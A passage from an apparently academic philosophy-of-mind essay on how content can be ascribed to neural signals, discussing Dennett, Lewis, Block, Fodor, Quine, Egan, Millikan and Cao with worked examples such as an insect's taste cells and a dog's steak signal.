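Only the pair (A, B), with A as x₁ and B as x₂, realizes this theory. If we remove the labels, all that remains of T is that one sensor excites x₁, which excites one motor cell, that another sensor excites x₂, which excites another motor cell, and that x₁ and x₂ inhibit each other. Both (A, B) and (B, A) realize this version. As Lewis says of the detective's story, there is no such thing as *the* occupant of a doubly occupied role.

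Someone who knew the insect's connections but not the labels would have four possibilities to consider. In each, S2 has the label not given to S1, and M2 has the label not given to M1.

| S1 responds to | M1 makes the mouthparts | What A seems to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar | Extend | "Food here" |
| Bitter substances | Withdraw | "Something harmful here" |
| Sugar | Withdraw | Unclear, since its cause suggests food and its effect suggests harm |
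| Bitter substances | Extend | Unclear, since its cause suggests harm and its effect suggests food |

These could also be four different insects in which A, B and the connections between them are the same. A's content in the second insect is the reverse of its content in the first. In the other two, A seems to have no content, at least on Dennett's account, because an insect that recoiled from sugar and fed on bitter plants would normally do badly. If the sweet plants in its habitat were poisonous, however, A could signal harm.

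The number of possible labellings grows quickly with the number of channels. If n channels are interchangeable from the inside, there are n! ways (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) to match them with n stimuli, which is 2 for two channels and 120 for five. There are as many ways to match the channels with n movements, so five channels allow 120 × 120, or 14,400, complete labellings. If the observer assumes that the animal responds suitably to every stimulus, 120 remain, because the stimulus on each channel then determines the movement.

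The observer can narrow down the 120 possible matchings by labeling channels at the periphery, but not by studying the inner connections further. Once the observer has identified the stimuli for three of the five channels, two matchings are left, and a fourth label decides between them. For the insect, one drop of sugar on S1 would be enough to settle the matching.

The example assumes that the channels are perfectly alike. If A inhibited B more strongly than B inhibited A, an observer could at least tell the two cells apart from the inside.

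Even with every label in place, T may have more than one realization. Suppose the insect has a spare cell, A*, with the same connections as A. Exchanging A and A* leaves T true, so by Lewis's rule the theory names neither. Their content is still determinate, because A and A* have the same causes and effects all the way to the periphery, and whatever one is about, the other is about too. Confusing A with B matters because their roles at the periphery differ, with one linking sugar to feeding and the other linking bitterness to withdrawal.

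### Counting the routes

In a real brain the channels are not separate lines. Suppose that each cell receives signals from ten others and sends signals to ten others, and that a central cell is five steps from the sense organs and five from the muscles. Then 10⁵, or 100,000, routes lead into the cell and another 100,000 lead out of it. Any incoming route can continue along any outgoing one, so 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, routes pass through this one cell on the way from the sense organs to the muscles. (The routes share most of their cells, so this does not require billions of neurons. The calculation also ignores loops, which would allow any number of routes.)

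This enormous number of routes does not explain why central events are hard to interpret, because a sensory cell ten steps from the muscles is also the starting point of 10¹⁰ routes, and a motor neuron ten steps from the senses is the end point of just as many. In one respect, the central cell is easier to trace. Its impulses are alike whatever causes them, so an observer could trace the ways in and the ways out separately, following 200,000 half-routes instead of 10 billion whole ones. But real brains have many paths that bypass any given central cell. If a stimulus also reaches the later cells by such a path, this shortcut fails, because the effect of an impulse may then depend on which stimulus caused it.

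An observer can directly see what makes a sensory cell fire and what a motor cell does. An experimenter can put sugar on S1 and watch it fire, or stimulate M1 and watch the mouthparts extend. But a central cell gets its input only from other cells and sends its output only to them.

### How secure is the content of a sensory cell?

This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the experimenter directly observes only the cause of the sensory cell's activity. If content also depends on effects, the cell's content depends on those 10 billion routes to the muscles.

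A neural signal's cause rules out many possible contents. Dennett compares neural signals with telegrams, which report only a few features of a situation. A cell can carry information only about the part of the stimulus it is sensitive to, so a touch receptor that responds to pressure but not to warmth carries no information about warmth. But this doesn't settle whether its impulse is about pressure on the skin or about the object pressing on it. Dennett suggests that the best place to start ascribing messages about objects may be where signals from vision and touch converge. Purely visual signals, or in some animals even signals from smell, may also qualify if the brain uses them to deal with objects. Whether it does depends on what happens downstream.

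The locust's stretch receptors, for example, are sensory cells, and what makes them fire is well understood. But physiologists still had to record what the flight muscles did to investigate whether the locust used the timing of the receptors' impulses.

The content of a sensory cell is still less open to dispute than that of a central cell. "Pressure here", "something solid here" and "an attacker here" are rival labels for a touch receptor's impulse, but they all concern whatever is pressing on one patch of skin. The rival labels for a central cell may not share a subject.

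### Long-arm and short-arm roles

S1's label, "sugar", refers to a substance outside the insect. A more cautious label would describe only the change in shape of a receptor molecule at the insect's surface. Which label to use is one of the disputes within conceptual role semantics, a family of theories that apply the idea of functional role to meaning.

According to *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block 1997), conceptual role theories hold that a representation's meaning is its role in an agent's cognitive life, for example in perception, thought and decision-making. This role includes the effects a thought would have had if stimuli or other states had been different. It excludes effects that have nothing to do with meaning, such as any boost happy thoughts give to the immune system. The theories extend functionalism, the view that a state is a mental state because of how it interacts with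 other states. In a foreword to the collection edited by Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard, Dennett places *Content and Consciousness* in this tradition and recalls that Gilbert Harman, later a leading advocate of conceptual role semantics, was one of the book's first supporters.

Fodor objected to a version of conceptual role semantics modelled on computing. He argued that if the meaning of "Napoleon won at Waterloo" were a set of instructions for finding that sentence in a library book, following them would lead only to more words, never to Napoleon. Dretske similarly complained that turning the crank faster won't produce ice cream if there is no cream in the machine. Both objections work against a theory that describes only how inner symbols affect one another. Like a dictionary in an unknown language, such a theory doesn't connect its symbols to anything else.

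Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, describes two ways of connecting the symbols with the world. A short-arm role stops roughly at the skin. It begins with stimuli at the body's surface or the output of the sense organs, and ends with bodily movements or signals leaving the motor cortex. Block prefers this approach, with a separate theory of reference to explain how the symbols relate to things outside. A long-arm role, which Harman favours, includes the outside things themselves. On Harman's view, a concept is the concept of red partly because it is involved in perceiving red objects.

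The philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth story shows why a short-arm role is not enough by itself to determine a state's content. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that its lakes contain another liquid, XYZ, which people there call "water" and cannot tell from water. A person on Earth and an exact duplicate on Twin Earth have inner states with the same short-arm roles, but only the person on Earth is thinking about water. The coin machine moved to Panama is a less fanciful case. Its state Q has the same short-arm role in both countries, but the machine is supposed to accept different coins in each.

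Long-arm roles are difficult to specify. Suppose an astronaut from Earth lands in a lake of XYZ and radios home "Surrounded by water". The astronaut's word is connected with XYZ at that moment, so the message seems true. Harman, who agrees with Putnam that it is false, replies that the role depends on the normal context, in which the astronaut uses the word to refer to water. The "normally" in Dennett's source condition plays much the same part.

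Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms. Harman explains this by including experts' use of the word in its role. Block objects that Harman's roles then contain the machinery of a theory of reference. Cutting a long-arm role off at the skin leaves a short-arm role. If the part removed is an ordinary theory of reference, Harman's approach differs only in wording from one that combines short-arm roles with a theory of reference.

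For neural signals, it probably makes little difference whether one theory covers both sides of the skin or each side has its own. But some theory has to cover the outside, because a short-arm role doesn't allow for misrepresentation. Suppose an artificial sweetener affects the insect's receptor molecules the same way sugar does. "A receptor molecule changed shape" is true in both cases. An observer can say that the sweetener fooled the insect only if the signal's label mentions sugar or food.

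The chain of effects also has to extend beyond the body. Dennett observes that what is appropriate for an animal is usually a change in its surroundings or in its relation to them, not a particular set of muscle contractions. If a dog fails to get a piece of meat off a table in one way, it tries another. Dennett also quotes a summary of experiments by the psychologist Karl Lashley, according to which a rat that has learned to run a maze for a reward will roll through it if its legs have been amputated. Running and rolling both get the rat to the reward, but a list of muscle contractions would not show this. So an observer has to trace a signal to the muscles to discover what it does, but has to look beyond them to describe it.

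### Could two brains ever share a content?

If a signal's content depends on its role in the whole network, any difference between two networks might change that content. Connections differ from brain to brain and change over time within each brain. If the insect in the example learned to avoid a place where it was attacked while feeding, cell A would have an effect that it lacks in other insects of the same species. If every cause and effect counts, A's content in this insect would then differ from its content in the others.

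Holism is the view that every part of the role counts. The same problem arises for words. Suppose one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another does not. If all inferences count, the two people mean different things by "tiger", so they aren't disagreeing when one says that tigers are dangerous and the other denies it. A person also couldn't change their mind about tigers, because the change would give the word a new meaning.

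Fodor and Lepore, two of the best-known critics of conceptual role semantics, argue against it in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* and their 1992 book, *Holism*. According to Block, they argue in the book that conceptual role semantics leads to holism unless there is a principled way to count only some inferences, and that holism makes a workable psychology of meaning impossible. Even a simple generalization such as "animals approach what they represent as food" would be useless if no two animals could represent anything as food in the same sense.

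Fodor and Lepore also argue that total roles don't combine as meanings should. People understand new phrases by understanding the words in them, but someone may infer danger from "rattling snake" without inferring it from "rattling" or "snake" alone. Block answers that a word's role can include what it does in combination with other words. A nerve impulse's role has to include such combined effects anyway, since one impulse can't fire a cell with a threshold of 3 by itself but can when two others arrive with it.

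One reply to the main objection is that contents can be similar without being the same. Block compares this to the way decision theory replaced all-or-nothing belief with degrees of belief. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, grants that holism has the problems Fodor and Lepore describe in principle, but argues it can avoid them in practice. Lewis's method also tolerates small differences, because he lets T be a choice among many slightly weaker theories, each of which keeps most of the platitudes. A state can therefore occupy its role even if a few of the platitudes are false.

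Judging whether two central cells have similar contents requires a common standard. The periphery provides one, because sugar and mouthparts are the same for every insect of a species. For example, an experimenter could activate cell A in two insects under 100 combinations of taste, hunger and other conditions, and count how often the insects make the same movement. Comparing the contents of neighbouring cells instead would raise the same question about the neighbours.

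However, two states that are each similar to a third need not be similar to each other. Suppose that two insects' states share a content if they match in at least 90 tests out of 100. The first insect might differ from the second in 8 tests, and the second from the third in 8 other tests. Then the first and third differ in 16 tests, so they do not share a content, although each shares one with the second. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks each state has one definite content. It matters less to Dennett, who regards all ascriptions of content as approximate.

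Another reply is that only part of the role helps to fix meaning. Perhaps the inference from "tiger" to "animal" counts and the inference to "dangerous" does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* explains that this reply seems to require a distinction between analytic statements, which are true by meaning alone, and synthetic statements, which are not. Quine attacked that distinction in 1951. Boghossian's *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* quotes Fodor and Lepore's conclusion that conceptual role semantics is false if Quine was right.

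Many philosophers have since become more optimistic about drawing such a distinction. *Holophobia* argues that a weaker distinction is enough, based on what a cognitive system treats *as if* it were analytic. But a role can also be too narrow. Block points out that inferences that seem analytic may not distinguish "cat" from "dog". In the insect, if the only effect that counted was that the mouthparts moved, regardless of direction, A and B would have the same effect.

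Dennett's two conditions suggest a different restriction for neural signals, one that does not depend on analytic truths. A signal's content depends only on the causes and effects that explain why natural selection or learning preserved its connections. In the insect, these run from sugar to feeding. Learning to avoid one place can add to what the insect knows without changing what A is about, so A can have the same content in this insect as in the rest of the species. This restriction is consistent with the argument that the chain runs to the senses and muscles, because the argument implies that an observer must follow a relevant path to its end, not that every path is relevant.

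The restriction depends on facts about an animal's history that may be hard to establish and may fit more than one description, as they did for the frog. It also reduces the physiologist's work less than one might hope. The start of a path doesn't show whether it leads to feeding or to a useless twitch, so a physiologist may have to trace a great many paths just to find out that they don't matter.

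## Why sentences fit central states only roughly

Suppose a physiologist has traced every relevant path through a dog's nervous system and knows exactly what each signal does. The physiologist still has to say in words what each signal is about, and almost any sentence will imply something that the signal's causes and effects do not support.

### Steak, meat or food

Dennett gives the content "there's a steak" to the visual signal produced when the dog on the ice sees a steak, but leaves the choice of noun for later. He argues that "food" is too vague, because the dog prefers steak to dog biscuits and the signal's effects reflect that preference. "Meat" is too specific, because meat is part of a butchered animal, and nothing a dog does could show that it recognises the steak as part of one. "Beefsteak" would also credit the dog with knowing which animal the steak came from.

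Further tests might not produce a better word. They might show that the signal fires for steak, pork chops and smoked bones but not for biscuits or raw liver, and English has no noun for just that group. Dennett imagines a neurologist who invents a language, Doggish, with words that match the distinctions a dog's brain makes, but he doubts that it would be worth the trouble. Nobody could translate Doggish exactly into English, because it would be invented to mark distinctions that English lacks. The dog would not think in Doggish, which would only be the neurologist's way of describing the dog's brain. If two neurologists disagreed about whether a Doggish word fitted a signal, they would have to check the signal's causes and effects.

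Dennett's advice is to use ordinary English, choose words that imply as little as possible, and warn readers not to draw further conclusions from the dictionary definitions of those words. People manage with rough wording among themselves, since few of those who talk about steak could define it or cut one from a side of beef. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because people who can't define steak can leave that to butchers, which a dog can't do.

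### One order, many sentences

No English word fits the dog's signal, but in speech several English sentences may fit a single signal equally well. The lowest signals in Dennett's hierarchy of speech amount to orders such as "tongue forward", and those above them select sequences of sounds. A written sentence would be too specific even for these higher signals, because "She can't bear her face" and "She can't bare her face" sound the same.

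Exact words sometimes matter, as when a person takes an oath or recites a poem, and then a higher signal's content can include a quotation, such as "say: 'I do solemnly swear'". But a speaker usually wants to have some effect on a listener, and many sentences would do. A signal with the content "apologise!" might lead to "Pardon", "Terribly sorry" or "Excuse me". The neurologist could list every phrase the signal might produce, but the list would be unwieldy and would grow whenever the speaker learned a new one. The neurologist could instead try to name the proposition that, as philosophers often say, sentences with the same meaning all express. Dennett objects that propositions "allow too much", presumably because the same proposition can be expressed by sentences that this speaker would never produce.

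The label "apologise!" is rough but not arbitrary. Dennett expects each level of the hierarchy to have its own kind of mistake. Someone who says "tewwibwy sowwy" has the right words but the wrong sounds, and someone who says "I'm terribly silly – I mean, sorry!" has picked a wrong word. Someone who says "Oops, dammit!" has produced the words correctly but has not apologised. An observer who described only the sounds could not explain what went wrong in the last case.

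### Why the argument runs only one way

Rough labels matter more because people draw conclusions from them. In an example from the thesis, Smith, who was Jones's uncle and the treasurer of the local Rotary Club, has just died. It follows that Jones has lost an uncle and the club has lost its treasurer. But what a message conveys depends on what the receiver already knows. If Jones doesn't know that his uncle was the treasurer, hearing about the club's loss will not tell him that his uncle has died.

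Dennett supports this point with information theory, which measures a message by how much uncertainty it removes. Learning which of *n* equally likely possibilities is actual provides log₂ *n* bits. "This is Friday" therefore gives about 2.81 bits (log₂ 7) to someone who wakes from a coma with no idea of the day, 2.32 bits to someone who knows only that it is one of the five working days, and none to someone who knows that yesterday was Thursday. These figures measure the amount of information but not its content, so "This is Tuesday" would also give the coma patient 2.81 bits.

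A person's knowledge does not divide neatly into sentences. A child who has learned a little arithmetic can say that four is half of eight, that four is a 250,000th of a million, and so on. No finite list of such statements covers everything the child knows about four. The child might not understand a general statement that covered them all.

Dennett concludes that ascribing sentences to neural signals can never be fully systematic. If it were, an observer could work out what will happen in the brain from the contents alone. "There's a steak" and "steaks come from cattle" together imply that part of a cow is lying on the ice, but the dog's brain may contain no signal with that content. To find out which consequences hold for the dog, the observer has to look at what its signals do, which is what the contents were supposed to predict. So the reasoning must run "all in one direction", from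 a signal's function to its content. An observer can't argue from a signal's content to its function or to the content of the next signal.

Another reason for this restriction is that ascribing a content assumes that the signal's effects suit the animal's situation. We cannot predict from the label "there's a steak" that the signal will also set off a useless twitch.

The rule is too strict as a description of research, because scientists constantly use contents to guess at functions. If a signal seems to mean "there's a steak", they can reasonably predict that the dog will look for a way round the ice. Dennett admits that a neurologist who refused to interpret anything would have trouble thinking of hypotheses to test. The rule is more plausible as a rule about evidence. If the dog ignores an easy way round, the neurologist has to reconsider the label, but a label is never evidence that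 a recording is wrong.

A critic could also reject Dennett's premise that neural signals have no parts that are "even remotely semantic parts", comparable to the words in a sentence. If the brain did use something like sentences, an observer who had learned their vocabulary and grammar might predict many inferences from their form alone.

### The hope of reading the brain's code

Harman argued that the brain has an inner language, in roughly the sense of a system of representation. He reasoned that because people have beliefs and desires, a good psychological theory needs inner states that represent things. These states require a system of representation, which he identified with the language in which a person thinks. *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, which Dennett reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1981), asks whether a scientist could learn to read such a language. The scientist might use the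 beliefs that Sam, an art critic, admits to as a Rosetta Stone, and then read what Sam really thinks of his son's paintings.

Dennett sets six conditions for a genuine brain-writing hypothesis:

1. The code has a grammar and a finite vocabulary, so that someone who has learned them can read sentences they have never seen before.
2. Different symbols differ physically. They need not look like letters. Their positions in the brain might distinguish the words, for example, and differences in voltage might mark the word order.
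3. Some practical instrument can detect the symbols.
4. The decoded sentences fit what the person says and does and could be expected to know. A text that failed this test would be a marvel, like the Lord's Prayer written in freckles on a man's back, but it would not be a record of his beliefs.
5. The brain has a mechanism that reads the sentences and uses them to control behaviour.
6. The decoded beliefs are mostly consistent. A sentence such as "My brother is an only child" suggests a bad translation or, if the person really does assert it, an illness.

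The requirement for a reading mechanism repeats the effect condition. Dennett says that even if a scientist found a person's known beliefs written all over the cortex, there would be no theory of brain writing until someone discovered what used the writing. The requirement for an instrument is less fundamental, because the brain might still contain writing that no instrument could detect.

A scientist who can read brain writing should also be able to write it. Dennett imagines one who rewires Tom's brain to try to add the false belief "I have an older brother living in Cleveland". When a friend in a bar asks Tom whether he has any brothers or sisters, Tom mentions the brother. The friend then asks for the brother's name. Tom may realise that he has no brother and wonder what he was saying, or he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. In neither case has the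 scientist given Tom a new belief. To believe he had a brother, Tom would need many related beliefs, such as what the brother is called and why they never meet. Joan Straumanis pointed out to Dennett that Tom might unconsciously invent these supporting beliefs himself.

The story shows that one sentence in the brain isn't enough for a belief. But as Dennett acknowledges, beliefs could still be sentences, because the scientist might have succeeded by writing in enough of them.

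### Too many beliefs to write down

Storage is a stronger objection to the idea that all beliefs are sentences in the brain. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, estimated that a machine would need about 100,000 items of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. Dennett thinks this is far too low. Anyone who knows what salt is also believes that it isn't green, that tweed coats aren't made of it, and that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant. The list of such beliefs seems endless, and a brain has no room to store an endless list.

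Storing a core of sentences and deriving the rest when needed would still require some information that is not stored as sentences. The mechanism that derives the rest must have information about which sentences to retrieve and what follows from what. If it stores this information as sentences, it needs another mechanism to consult them, and so on without end. At some point the brain has to act correctly without consulting a sentence. Dennett concludes that writing is a "dependent form of information storage", since it works only in a system that also stores information in some other way.

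This leaves room for some brain writing, which Dennett finds most plausible for judgements, the thoughts that occur to a person one at a time. If it occurs to someone that our mothers bore us, they know whether they are thinking of birth or of boredom, so the thought has a more definite structure than the spoken words. Beliefs are often less definite. A person watching a shell game has a belief at every moment about which shell hides the pea, but it is hard to believe that the brain keeps writing "now it's on the left" and rubbing it out. Putting such a belief into words may make it sound more precise than it was.

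For this reason, a scientist who could read every judgement might still not know what a person believes. If Sam's last thought is that he fathered a great artist, he may be deceiving himself.

### Nine light bulbs

A code may have no grammar to learn. Dennett describes a row of nine light bulbs, each on or off, whose 2⁹, or 512, patterns can transmit any number from 0 to 511. If the patterns follow binary notation, a person who learns the rule can read patterns they have never seen. But the sender could assign numbers to patterns at random, and the bulbs would transmit the numbers just as well to anyone with the full list of assignments.

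An outsider without the list who had learned the numbers for 500 of the patterns could not work out the other 12. There are 12!, or 479,001,600, ways to match those patterns with the remaining 12 numbers, and knowing the first 500 would not help to identify the right one. Similarly, a decoder trained on some of the states in such a system would not help with the rest.

Dennett thinks the brain obviously uses unlearnable codes for some narrow purposes, but he leaves open whether it could rely on them in general. If it could, we could translate its states only one at a time, by finding each state's role in the behaviour of the whole system. Where rival translations fit the behaviour equally well, the content would be indeterminate.

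### The language of thought

The best-known case for brain writing is Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975), which holds that thinking is computation on sentences in an inner language, which philosophers often call Mentalese. Fodor later argued that this explains why anyone who can think that the dog bit the man can also think that the man bit the dog. We would expect this if the two thoughts contain the same symbols in a different order. With a code like that of the randomly numbered bulbs, we would have no reason to expect that a brain able to represent one could also represent the other.

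This is a serious point against using the bulbs as a model of human thought, but it is less clear that it applies to the dog, or to all the states that guide a person's behaviour. Dennett's review of Fodor's book describes a chess program that, according to a rival programmer, thinks it should get its queen out early. The description is useful to an opponent, but the program contains no such sentence. The tendency comes from many features of the program working together. Fodor replied that particular thoughts must be written down, but general tendencies of this kind need not be. If he is right, even a brain with a language of thought could be in many states that English describes only roughly.

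Finding Mentalese in the brain would also give the scientist a new text to interpret, as Dennett (1990) points out in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*. The discovery might still help a great deal. Dennett imagines a man named Paul who scribbles "GRAND LEGS – SEIZE OURS!" just before falling into a coma. Evidence from the brain shows that Paul intended to write French, in which the words mean "Large legacy – sixteen bears!" Paul had expected a fortune from a rich uncle but got the bears instead.

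In other cases, what is written in the brain might be as puzzling as the person's behavior. While umpiring a baseball game, Dennett once jerked his thumb to signal that a runner was out while shouting "Safe!" Afterwards he could not say which he had meant. A brain scan might show both intentions written in the appropriate places.

On Fodor's theory, the simplest symbols of Mentalese get their content from causal connections with things in the world, so he would not look for another text to interpret them. Dennett's argument therefore does not refute the language of thought, but it does show that an observer could know how the symbols combine and still have to find out what each one is about.

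### Could there be two right translations?

Quine argued that even a complete record of how people use their words may not determine what the words mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* illustrates this with a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist writes down "rabbit" and tests it by pointing at other things and asking "gavagai?". Every test that supports "rabbit" also supports "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. Quine's claim is that no fact makes one translation right and the other wrong, so more evidence would not settle the choice.

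Some of Quine's rival translations are more troubling than this one. Darmstadter notes in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief* that two equally legitimate translations of a sentence might differ in whether they are true. If the speaker sincerely accepts the sentence, it is then unclear whether to credit them with a true or a false belief.

Lewis accepted a mild indeterminacy of the "gavagai" kind but not a radical one. If two interpretations gave a person wildly different beliefs and both met every requirement, Lewis would conclude that some requirement was still missing. He later proposed the requirement that words refer, where possible, to natural kinds of thing, and a rabbit is a more natural candidate than an undetached rabbit part. A critic may ask why we should favour natural kinds when interpreting a speaker's words or a dog's neural signals. For the dog, a partial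 answer is that selection and learning respond to what makes a difference to the animal, and artificial groupings rarely do.

Dennett agrees with Quine that nothing rules out a tie between two interpretations, but thinks a radical tie would almost never occur. *On the nature of purpose*, an essay about Dennett's letters to the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, quotes the comparison with a crossword. It is hard to compose even a small crossword with two complete solutions. It would be far harder to produce two versions of Google Translate that gave conflicting translations but worked equally well for everything people have ever said. Cryptographers rely on the same improbability when they assume that a solution that makes sense of a long message is the right one.

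Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, calculated how long a coded message must be for this assumption to be safe. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, or about 2⁸⁸. English is so repetitive that each additional letter of the message rules out, on average, about eight-ninths of the remaining wrong keys. A three-letter message could be "dog" or "cat", but after about 28 letters usually only one key gives readable English. At 40 letters, the chance that a wrong key also works is less than one in 100 billion.

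The calculation does not carry over directly to brains, because it assumes that the cryptographer knows the message is in English and that one short key applies throughout. With the randomly numbered bulbs, the key is as long as the list of patterns, so solving part of the code does not help with the rest. A brain whose states need translating one by one might be more like the bulbs. Dennett relies instead on the many constraints that a person's body, surroundings, life and evolutionary history put on any interpretation. Those constraints are a good reason to expect few radical ties, but nobody has calculated how few.

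The cryptographer's argument is also about solutions that differ greatly, so it might make it nearly certain that the dog's signal concerns something to eat without deciding between "steak" and "meat". Dennett does not expect it to decide. In *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett* (2013), he compares describing a brain structure with such words to putting a comment beside a few lines of computer code. A good comment is an illuminating label, but it does not translate a formula in "Brainish". When two interpretations seem to tie, more facts about behaviour and dispositions usually decide between them. If a tie survived all those facts, there would be no deeper fact about which interpretation was right.

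Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, agrees that what selection or learning has favoured is often vague, but holds that the vagueness is "local, not holistic". Most contents would then be definite within fairly narrow limits. In practice this is close to Dennett's view, since both expect the dog's signal to be about food and both allow some doubt about the exact word. But Millikan thinks an interpretation is a guess at a fact about what nature designed the state to do, and that this fact determines whether the interpretation is right, whereas Dennett thinks claims about nature's designs are themselves interpretations.

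### Is content only a gloss?

Egan goes further than Dennett in separating content from the workings of the brain. *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* treats the vehicles of content as real parts of the brain but explains the contents by their usefulness to whoever ascribes them. Egan develops this view in the 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*. According to Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, no special relation has to connect a brain state with what it represents, and the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. Egan calls an ascription of content a "gloss", meaning an informal description that people give for particular purposes.

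In David Marr's theory of vision, for example, an early stage of the visual system takes in the intensity of light at points in an image and outputs the rate at which it changes from place to place. Egan regards this mathematical description as a way of stating how the mechanism's causes and effects are organised. A scientist may add that the output represents the edge of an object. The scientist can then count some outputs as accurate and others as mistakes, and can connect the mechanism with the ability to be explained, seeing where things are. But Egan thinks the mechanism and its normal environment are enough to explain why the animal succeeds.

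The frog's signal can therefore mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", depending on whether the scientist is studying the frog's place in its habitat, its survival or how it catches prey. Egan does not have to choose between Millikan and Neander, because their answers suit different questions.

Egan compares ascribing a belief to measuring a temperature. When the air warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the number doubles, but the air does not become twice as hot. In Fahrenheit, the same change is from 50 to 68. The numbers help people describe and predict temperature, but not everything true of the numbers is true of the air. Similarly, "Ann believes that it is raining" may pick out a real state of Ann's brain even if that state has no words or grammar. Dennett's warning about "steak" can be understood in the same way. Only some of what follows from the word holds for the dog,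 and we can find out which only by investigating the dog.

Realists about content accept much of this but reject the conclusion. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, replies that being unable to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent does not imply that they represent nothing, or that the choice is up to us. Some ascriptions are plainly wrong, given how the mechanism works and where the animal lives. It also does not matter that the same kind of state might have meant something else in another system. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, but it still measures altitude when installed in an aircraft.

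Orlandi also questions the comparison with temperature, because choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit is arbitrary in a way that choosing which belief to ascribe is not. And if content is only a description, Egan has to explain why the description works so well. For example, saying that Ann believes it is raining picks out the state that makes her take an umbrella. Realists explain this by saying that the state represents rain.

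Orlandi is right that rough wording does not make content unreal. The dog's signal could have a definite content for which English has no word, and Doggish would then have a use after all. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, likewise treats how definite an animal's thoughts are as a question of detail, to be settled partly by studying its behaviour. But Egan can answer the question about the umbrella without mentioning representation. The state normally occurs when it rains, and it leads to behaviour that suits rain. If the realist means more than this by "represents rain", the success of the description is not yet evidence for the additional claim.

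Heemskerk objects in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* that Egan's view would reduce talk of content to a way of marketing research, and defends the role of content in explanation. The objection is too harsh on Egan's gloss, since sorting a mechanism's outputs into successes and mistakes is part of the science. But it does raise the question of whether a scientist could decide what counts as a mistake without assuming that the state already has content.

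Other critics doubt that Egan can treat vehicles and computations as real while treating content as a gloss. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that it is also indeterminate which physical states count as the vehicles. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, raises a similar problem for the computation. Consider a device that outputs 5 volts when both of its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, the device computes AND, since the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the labels are swapped, the same device computes OR, since the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

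Some of the philosophers Shagrir discusses look to the device's surroundings for an answer. Suppose a lift has two doors, each input is at 5 volts when its door is shut, and the lift can move only when the output is at 5 volts. An engineer may say that the lift moves only if both doors are shut, or that it stops if either door is open. The first description uses AND and the second uses OR, but both describe the same behaviour in every case.

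## Attempts to fix content without tracing the whole network

An engineer can find out what 5 volts stands for in the lift by following a wire to a door. Doing the same in a brain may mean following billions of routes, so philosophers and neuroscientists have looked for rules that assign content to a central event from information that is easier to get. Some rules use only the next cell in line. Others use success in a task, statistics, or similarities among a brain's states. To find out how much tracing a rule avoids, one can apply it to a cell in the middle of a network and check whether it still relies on information about the senses and muscles.

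### The next cell as the receiver

Teleosemantic theories, such as Millikan's, base content on biological functions. For Millikan, a signal's content depends on what its consumer does with it, and the most obvious consumer of a neuron's signal is the next neuron. If the next neuron is the consumer, an interpreter has to trace only one step. The philosopher Rosa Cao examined this idea in *A Teleosemantic Approach to Information in the Brain* (2012). But the next neuron never deals with food or faces. Artiga, in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, quotes Cao's remark that a neuron's world "consists entirely of more neurons and the supporting cells around them". A signal that the neuron consumes can hardly be about anything else. Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, quote Cao's suggestion that such a signal would mean something like "I'm active! I'm active!"

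This content is definite, and it can be wrong. Synapses occasionally release a packet of neurotransmitter when no impulse has arrived, which would count as a false "I'm active". But the rule gives the same content to a cell that fires for sugar and a cell that fires for bitterness, so it can't explain why anyone would call the first a food signal.

Cao concludes that a single neuron is the wrong place to look for content about the outside world, but does not think that brains represent only their own activity. Cao compares the neuron to the man in Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese notes by following a rulebook. His answers make sense to people outside the room, but he has no idea what they are about.

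On Cao's account, a system can receive a signal about the outside world only if it can act in that world in ways that affect its own rewards and has some flexibility in how it responds. Large groups of neurons usually fail this test too, since most activity in sensory areas can't produce movement without help from other areas. According to Cao, groups of neurons become fully competent receivers only when they "close the loop from the external inputs to the external outputs", so in practice the receiver is the whole animal. An interpreter who wants to learn about food therefore has to trace the whole loop, because stopping at the next cell reveals only facts about that cell.

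Hutto and Myin accept what Cao says about single neurons and extend it to all neural activity. They hold that the brain responds to features of the world and influences behaviour without representing anything. They also warn against thinking of information as stuff that neurons pick up, store and pass along. The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't show that neural activity lacks content. On Dennett's view, content isn't something extra in the brain, and an observer can still ask whether a signal's causes and effects fit the meaning "food" better than "danger".

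Artiga defends the search for receivers inside the brain. Neuroscientists use evidence to argue about which areas send and which receive, so the division need not be arbitrary, even though a neuron may have anything from one to 100,000 synaptic inputs. For example, two areas of the human brain, the occipital face area and the fusiform face area, respond strongly to faces. On one hypothesis, the occipital area detects a face and sends its output to the fusiform area, which identifies whose face it is. On a rival hypothesis, the fusiform area first classes the image as a face, and the occipital area then analyses the details. Some patients with damage to the occipital area can still tell that they are looking at a face, which counts against the first hypothesis. This evidence bears on which area sends and which receives, but researchers learned that the messages concern faces by showing people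 faces.

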